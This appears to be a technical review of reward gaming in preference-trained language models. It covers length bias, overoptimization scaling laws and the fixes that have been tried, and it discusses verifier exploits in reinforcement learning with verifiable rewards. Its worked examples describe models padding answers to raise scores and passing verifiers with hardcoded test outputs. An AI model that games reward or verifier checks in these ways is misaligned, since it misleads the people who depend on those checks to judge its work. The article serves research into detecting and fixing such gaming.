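# Fixes for reward gaming in preference-trained language models, and what they predict for verifier exploits

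## How preference training and verifier training reward a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, engineers train a second model on those comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. Developers still use RLHF, mainly to shape the style of answers. Since late 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward. RLVR produced reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer.

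Both methods train a model to raise a score that only stands in for quality. From 2020 on, models trained on human preferences learned to write longer, more formatted and more flattering answers than people wanted, because those traits raised the score. Did engineers' fixes remove these habits, or did the habits survive or change form under harder tests? And does that record reliably predict what will happen when engineers try to fix the flaws in the programs that check reasoning models?

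### Learning a score from comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the method that later work follows. To build a model that summarizes Reddit posts well, they started with one that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

The researchers first collected preference data by paying labelers to read a post and two summaries of it, then pick the better summary. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. The judgments were noisy even with close supervision. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

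Next they fitted a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number for each answer. The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. In the second case, training pulls the two scores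 toward each other. If 73 of every 100 labelers pick A, the difference settles close to 1.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the predictions, which complicates combining several reward models. The data record which answer won but not why, so a labeler who picked A because it was accurate leaves the same record as one who picked it because it looked thorough.

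In the last step, Stiennon and colleagues trained the summarizing model with reinforcement learning: the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes well-scored answers more probable. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was not the bare score but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training now gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this stage began. The subtracted part is the KL penalty. Averaged over the model's answers it equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw when it learned to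 score. The recipe worked well by their main measure. Labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

Lambert derives the exact optimum of this penalized objective. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

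The optimal model's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, and the scores have more influence as β shrinks. Real training only approximates this optimum, but we can use the formula to calculate what a given bias in the scores would do.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize against the same reward model, and it involves no training. The starting model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. Raising n has much the same effect as lowering β. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used values of n from 2 to 64, cite an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on how far the method can move from the starting model. That limit is about 1.8 at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 64. The method takes n answers' worth of computing for every prompt,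 but researchers like it because they can adjust the optimization pressure by changing only n.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, defines the gap between them for every possible answer as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, happens when training shifts the model toward answers with a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

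A slight labeler preference for padded answers is enough to make a reward model favor them. Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One answer is "100 °C." The other is "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. The boiling point is an important property of water, and knowing it can be useful in many everyday situations." Both are correct, but the second sentence of the longer answer is padding. If 55 of 100 labelers pick the longer answer because it looks more complete, then by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model will score it higher by log(55/45), or about 0.20.

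If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the formula for the optimum implies that at β = 1 the trained model pads 55% of the time, matching the labelers' split. At β = 0.1 it pads 88% of the time, and at β = 0.05, 98%. Padding becomes this frequent even though 45% of labelers preferred the short answer and most of the others may hardly have cared.

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer and ignores the size of its lead entirely. With four draws, a padded answer wins unless all four are short, so it wins 94% of the time, whether its lead is 0.20 or 0.02.

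The proxy reward rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Overoptimization begins when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, a pattern researchers measured in the early 2020s. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it penalizes a move toward padding as much as an equally large move toward accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not address the reward model's errors, and that engineers want the model to move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is real.

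### When a program gives the verdict

RLVR keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an output earns reward. Lambert gives two typical examples. For a question about the sum of the primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. For a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks for 0, 1 and 55. Usually, a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then samples many answers, makes the ones that passed more likely, and returns to the same problems, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

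Verifier training doesn't use labelers' preferences, so a slight preference for longer answers can't directly affect the reward. But a wrong answer can still earn reward if it passes the verifier's checks. For example, a function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1, 55 for 10 and 0 for every other input passes all three checks and earns the same reward as a real solution. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish false negatives, which reject correct answers and slow learning, from false positives, which accept wrong answers and so give training an error to exploit. An output that passes the verifier without doing the task is called a verifier exploit, and researchers have documented many since 2025.

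Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how reward can rise while correctness falls. Training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. It raises this sum regardless of the split between the two. Suppose a model's answers pass half the time and 10% of those passes are false, so the model is right 45% of the time. After further training, 80% of its answers pass but half of those passes are false, so the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 while the model is right only 40% of the time. Moya and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs exactly when the loss in correctness from a larger share of false passes exceeds the gain from a higher pass rate.

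In the padding example, a biased reward model scores the padded answer higher than the short one, so optimization changes the odds between them. A 0-or-1 verifier gives the real solution and the fake one the same score, so by the formula for the optimum, the odds between them stay where the starting model had them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 8% of the time, cheats successfully 2% of the time and otherwise fails, then strong optimization yields 80% honest solutions and 20% cheats, making both ten times as common.

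Studies disagree on whether real training behaves like a filter. Li and colleagues cite several that support the idea, finding that a trained model's exploits are ones the starting model already produced, and several others in which training amplified them. In their own small experiment on single-digit multiplication, a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on only a few problems tended to die out, while one that it accepted on most problems tended to spread, though the size of the training steps also mattered.

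Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to rewards that are less prone to overoptimization. The second reason is more plausible for a sum with one right answer than for code tested on three inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that a verifier's signal is objective but narrow, since a checker that reads only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

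### Four tests of a fix

Engineers have tried to repair both kinds of reward, and published results often report one number that improved. Four questions make the results comparable.

1. Does the targeted habit shrink in the model's own answers?
2. Does true quality hold?
3. Does the gain survive stronger optimization?
4. Does another habit grow in its place?

The wording of the first test matters because a reward model can look less biased on stored answer pairs while the model trained on it, which is the one people use, still pads its answers.

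A fix can pass the first test and fail the second. A penalty on every word would remove the padding in the boiling-point answer, but it would also cut short an explanation that needs ten steps. A fix is an overcorrection when it goes so far that it lowers quality or creates the opposite bias. Moya and colleagues set a similar standard for verifiers, which they call selective control. It requires that accepted errors become less frequent without making correct answers less frequent.

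The second test requires a source of truth outside the training reward, which is hard to get. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of an RLVR run (prompts, answers, verdicts, gradients) would be the same whether or not some of the accepted answers were wrong, so someone has to check the answers by other means. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the researchers trained a model on a deliberately degraded verifier while an exact one scored every answer, but few real tasks allow that. In preference training, the usual substitute is a larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used one, but warned that it might make the same errors as the smaller models because all had learned from the same data, so they added a second judge that had not seen those data.

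The third test identifies fixes that only delay reward gaming. In the boiling-point example, if better data cut the labelers' preference for padding from 55 in 100 to 52.5, the score difference halves, from 0.20 to 0.10. With β at 0.1, padded answers fall from 88% to 73%, which would look respectable in a results table. If β is then lowered to 0.05, the share returns to 88%, because halving the penalty exactly cancels halving the bias. Results at one strength of optimization may therefore be a poor guide to how a fix performs in a longer or less constrained run. The same doubt applies to a verifier patch tested early in training.

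Researchers can most easily skip the fourth test, because it measures something the fix did not target. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 for length and 0.1 for a bulleted list, and that half of the starting model's answers have each trait, independently. Under best-of-4, the winning answer contains a list 74% of the time. If the length bonus is removed, that rises to 94%, because the list bonus now decides every choice that length used to decide. This is bias substitution. The reward model became more accurate and the padding went away, but lists became more common than before, and nobody was tracking them. In RLVR, the corresponding case is a verifier patch that closes one false pass while the model's successful cheats move to another.

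## 2020–2022: the first length controls and the measurement of overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried from the start to keep length from distorting their results. They used only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and they set the task as writing the best summary under 48 tokens. The trained models still drifted toward the top of that range. A longer summary can cover more of a post, so labelers may have had good reason to pick it, but the researchers accepted that length could account for much of the measured improvement.

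### Correcting a comparison for length

They corrected for length by fitting a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome, to the labelers' comparisons. Its inputs were which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates how often labelers would prefer one model's summaries to another's if both were equally long. The correction lowered the models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

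The correction applied only to the comparison, so the model's summaries stayed long and the reward model kept favoring length. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model compare the old and new versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the reward model each preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% (an appendix table gives 66%). The reward model therefore had a length bias beyond any preference for length among the labelers.

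On news articles, the same kind of correction for length helped the model. Labelers rated its news summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average and the human-written ones 5.54, but the model's were shorter, at 175 characters against 314. According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the model's summaries scored higher once the researchers controlled for length. Whether the length-controlled comparison is fairer depends on why longer summaries score well, and a regression that uses only the text's length can't separate padding from useful content.

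The reward models also learned shortcuts other than length. About two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, where people often ask for advice. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, compared with 26% for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. The larger model was less biased on this test but did worse on another, which compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. It picked the single title 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller model.

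Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization experiment with open models and again found gains that grew with model size. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) makes such gains harder to interpret, because it reports that a reward for length alone reproduces most of RLHF's improvement over imitation training.

### What happened under stronger optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of models against an earlier version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty for some so that they could move further from the starting point. Cutting β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.0 nats (the unit for KL divergence computed with natural logarithms), and the most extreme model they sampled from reached 250. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

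Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. These human judgments are direct evidence of overoptimization, on one task and one reward model. For the final reward model, the researchers added over 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by two of the models trained against the earlier version, so that its training data included labels on the kind of text that optimization produces.

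In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked for overoptimization without the expense of having people judge every model. They split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The average scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. They also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training.

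The gap between the two scores measures how far training has exploited the quirks of one half of the data, but it can't measure a bias that both halves share. If 55 in 100 labelers prefer padding, both reward models will learn to favor padding, and their scores will agree while the answers get longer. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the check may also understate reward gaming because both of Anthropic's reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data. In their experiments, reward models from a different pretraining run scored a model's chosen answers significantly lower than reward models from the same run did, and the difference persisted as the reward models got larger.

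### A reward model in the place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization for many reward models. Human labels for this would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers simulated the human labelers.

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for an earlier project called InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and optimized language models against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any answer with little compute, they could track proxy and true reward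 together. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting model's average is 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

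### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they used the limit given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, as the divergence. They then looked for formulas that fit the average gold score R. Below, a and b stand for the paper's α and β, because β already denotes the weight of the KL penalty.

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

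Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Differentiating the formulas shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b times that distance. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting model's quality at d = a/b.

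The table below applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients. Both reward models have a = 1, and b is 0.25 for the weaker one and 0.20 for the better one.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
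| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks near n = 150, and a third of the gain is lost by n = 60,000. With the better one, quality peaks at a higher score near n = 1,400, then also declines. At n = 16 the two are only 0.09 apart, so a test at mild optimization would barely distinguish them.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36, where d = 2.72. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.48 and raises the peak score to 1.79.

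Both formulas fit the data well. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula describes the proxy score, which rose roughly in line with d, and the researchers couldn't find a formula that fit it well.

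Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the proxy were just the true reward plus independent random noise, with both following bell curves, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. With equal amounts of noise and real variation, half of each apparent gain would be real. They use length to illustrate how a decline could happen. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model extends the rule to lengths where it no longer holds. They mention having seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

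### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of model size, and *b* fell as size increased. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size, and only *b* changed. An engineer could therefore fit the curve on small reward models and forecast the peak for a larger one.

More data also helped, though the effect did not follow an equally simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold labels barely better than chance. Above that, proxies of every size improved with more data. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

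When Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, model size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

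Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh data. Suppose engineers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on new labels before each. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with one round. With the invented values above, two rounds would score 2.30, compared with 1.36 for one. They didn't test this and expected it to fail for very short rounds. Bai and colleagues had already tried the approach, updating reward models and language models about weekly, and crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better.

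### The KL penalty as a fix

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle closer to that point, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. They compared its effect to stopping training early.

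The penalty even widened the gap between the two rewards, since at a given distance the penalized models had higher proxy scores and no measurable gain in gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also noticed that their training algorithm's built-in limit on how far each update can move from a recent version of the model seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why.

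If the penalty only determines where optimization stops, finding the peak still requires human judgments or a good substitute. Eisenstein and colleagues later found the penalty worth keeping alongside more robust reward models, which raised the reward available at a given distance.

KL divergence also does not measure optimization consistently across methods. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so a limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide for the other. In a forum discussion of the paper, the researchers said they had used KL mostly because earlier studies did.

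### What engineers could believe at the end of 2022

By then an engineer could reasonably believe that optimizing against a learned reward helps at first and later hurts, and that larger reward models and more labels raise the peak and delay the decline but don't prevent it. In the formulas, the curve eventually turns down for any b above zero. A KL penalty was a convenient way to limit optimization, and collecting labels on the newest model's answers looked like the most promising way to optimize further.

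Human judges had established only part of this. They confirmed the rise and fall for OpenAI's summaries and rated Anthropic's assistants. Anthropic measured the gap between two reward models using the models' own scores, which depended on human labels. The curves, their dependence on size and data, and the KL penalty result came entirely from the simulation.

The simulation left out the problem that the length controls had targeted. If the gold reward model favored long answers, padding would count as true quality, and a proxy with the same bias would look accurate. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. They also caution that their formulas may break down once models can actively manipulate the reward.

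### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula fitted the rise and fall in quality well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than the choice between the two formulas. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

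Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they prove that no method can improve true reward by more than

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. Past the point where K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't help, and the only way to gain more is to collect more data. That becomes expensive quickly. If one ignores p and the small constants, doubling the largest possible gain means quadrupling log M, which takes an engineer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

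For the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, the formula gives a useful limit of 11.8 nats when p is at its maximum of 1. Their final models had moved 14 and 18 nats. They had not necessarily overshot, because reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently, but these figures suggest that the limit matters at realistic amounts of data. The bound levels off while Gao's curves turn down, because the bound assumes the best possible use of the comparisons and a real reward model can do worse.

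In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, while growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. The pattern held when the researchers made the labels noisy enough to flip a third of them. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human labels. They also simplified the optimization further, reweighting stored answers to imitate reinforcement learning instead of training a language model against the proxies.

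## 2023–2025: measuring length bias and removing it

The simulations of 2022 could not show how much of RLHF's success came from longer answers, because the reward model that stood in for people may have liked length too. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues took up the question in *A Long Way to Go*, with real preference data and open 7-billion-parameter models. They picked three datasets whose labels come from different places:

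- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies from a language model. The prompt for the worse reply includes an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so length explains almost none of the gain within a bin. These gains made up 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

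The WebGPT figure is shaky, because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the starting model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The share may be higher on Stack because the starting model's answers were already near the 256-token limit, so training had little room to lengthen them.

### A reward for nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer contains:

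R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer earns a reward of 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, as judged by AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators that run on OpenAI models.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
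| Standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Even if the simulated judges prefer long answers, that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the longest-of-8 answers averaged 141 tokens and lost, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 and won. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discourages the model from lengthening an answer by repetition, so it learns to describe more instead. If so, the length-only reward improved the answers by accident, and the learned reward models did no better than a token count.

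The labels favor longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer agrees with 56% of them on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. During training, the reward models never made confident predictions on most comparisons. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length appears to be the easiest pattern to learn from noisy data, so a reward model learns it first. A reward model for harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and training a language model to maximize its scores didn't lengthen answers.

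### Seven countermeasures

The researchers tried four changes to the reinforcement learning stage and three to the reward model's data. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard RLHF, so a win rate under 50% is a loss.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard RLHF) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Starting model, for comparison | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
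| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| No updates from long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Data balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only low-confidence comparisons | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

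"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. To balance the data, the researchers discarded comparisons until answers that were longer by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, won as often as they lost. For the mismatched pairs, they trained the reward model to score an answer to the right question above a good answer to a different one. Adding the mismatched pairs was the only change that cut the correlation with length without hurting the reward model's accuracy.

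No countermeasure worked in all three settings. Balancing produced the best single result, on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the starting model's and still beat standard RLHF. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it produced a reward model that was right on 53% of test comparisons, little better than chance.

### Correcting the judges

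An automated judge with a length bias can make a fix look better or worse than it is. By 2024 many developers of open models relied on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, cite earlier work on such comparisons that found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the number of distinct tokens in its answers, across a group of 13-billion-parameter models.

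Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, kept the judge and adjusted its verdicts with a logistic regression, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for human labels in 2020. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = (model's strength) + (effect of the instruction) + c × (length difference)

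Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that, the corrected log-odds is 0.11 and the win rate drops to about 53%.

The correction raised the Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Those votes were not corrected for length, so the result suggests GPT-4 gave length more weight than human voters did.

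Human voters also have style preferences, and Chatbot Arena offers its own adjustment, called style control. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression on the votes. Style control adds terms for the answers' length and formatting (headers, lists and bold text), so a model gets no credit for wins that these traits predict. Neither adjustment can separate padding from useful content, and the 2020 correction couldn't either.

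### Charging for length

The simplest fix inside training is a price per token. Singhal and colleagues added (1 − len(y)/N) × σ to the reward, where N is the starting model's average length and σ tracks how widely the rewards vary. An answer of N tokens keeps its score, and one twice as long loses σ. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used a fixed price α instead:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − α × len(y)

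Suppose the padded boiling-point answer is 25 tokens longer than the short one. A penalty of α = 0.008 per token then cancels its undeserved lead of 0.20, leaving no lead for stronger optimization to magnify. But on another question, a complete explanation might run 200 tokens longer than a partial one and deserve a reward 1.0 higher. The same penalty deducts 1.6 more from the complete explanation, putting the partial one 0.6 ahead. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving the partial explanation rather than the complete one would be about 400 times the starting model's, and stronger optimization would raise them further.

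In *A Long Way to Go*, the length penalty broke training in two settings and lowered quality in the third. To allow for biased judges, Chen and colleagues ran many training configurations, plotted each model's win score against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length. In their tests, a length penalty raised the best scores. Limiting the size of each training update more tightly also helped, by about 2.5 points. Increasing the KL penalty held length down but lowered the win score. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing among these settings, and turned to the reward model.

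### Splitting the reward in two

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs, a technique called a product of experts:

combined score ∝ (main model's score) × (small model's score)

The main reward model has 7 billion parameters. The small one has 560 million, learns faster, and receives input with random noise that blurs its meaning but leaves its length intact. If the small model already predicts that the longer answer wins, the main model gains little by learning to favor length too. The small model is then discarded, and the language model trains on the main model's scores alone.

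Answers from their Alpaca-based model averaged 586 tokens, compared with 689 after standard RLHF and 513 for the starting model. Human judges gave the new method a 57% win rate against standard RLHF and 54% against the starting model. By that measure, standard RLHF had not improved on the starting model, though the researchers used only a small number of human evaluations. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the bias without eliminating it. The small model isn't trained to learn length specifically, so it may also learn other easy patterns, some of which could be real signs of quality.

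*ODIN* makes the division explicit. Its reward model produces two numbers for each answer, Q for quality and L for length, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to their sum. Training also minimizes a second term:

|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when Q has no correlation with length and L has a perfect one. Reinforcement learning then uses Q alone. Chen and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given length, their models also outscored models trained with an ordinary reward model and a larger tuning budget, under two reinforcement learning algorithms.

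Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships. A reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls can have zero correlation with length and still encourage the model to lengthen short answers.

### Length in direct preference optimization

Many open models skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the optimal model, π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), and solves it for the reward:

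r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

An answer's implicit reward is thus β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so s(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] replaces the reward model's score. Training then adjusts the language model directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

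DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when the preferred answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues measured this gap in two standard datasets and found 80 tokens against 76 for Anthropic's dialogues and 38 against 35 for the Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the answers grew longer as β shrank.

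Their fix repeats the derivation with a price of α per token in the objective. The Bradley-Terry formula then gains one term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + α(len(A) − len(B))))

In the boiling-point example, α = 0.008 makes the added term 0.20 when A is the padded answer. The formula now predicts that the padded answer wins 55% of the time even if s(A) and s(B) are equal. This matches the labels, so fitting them does not require making padding more common.

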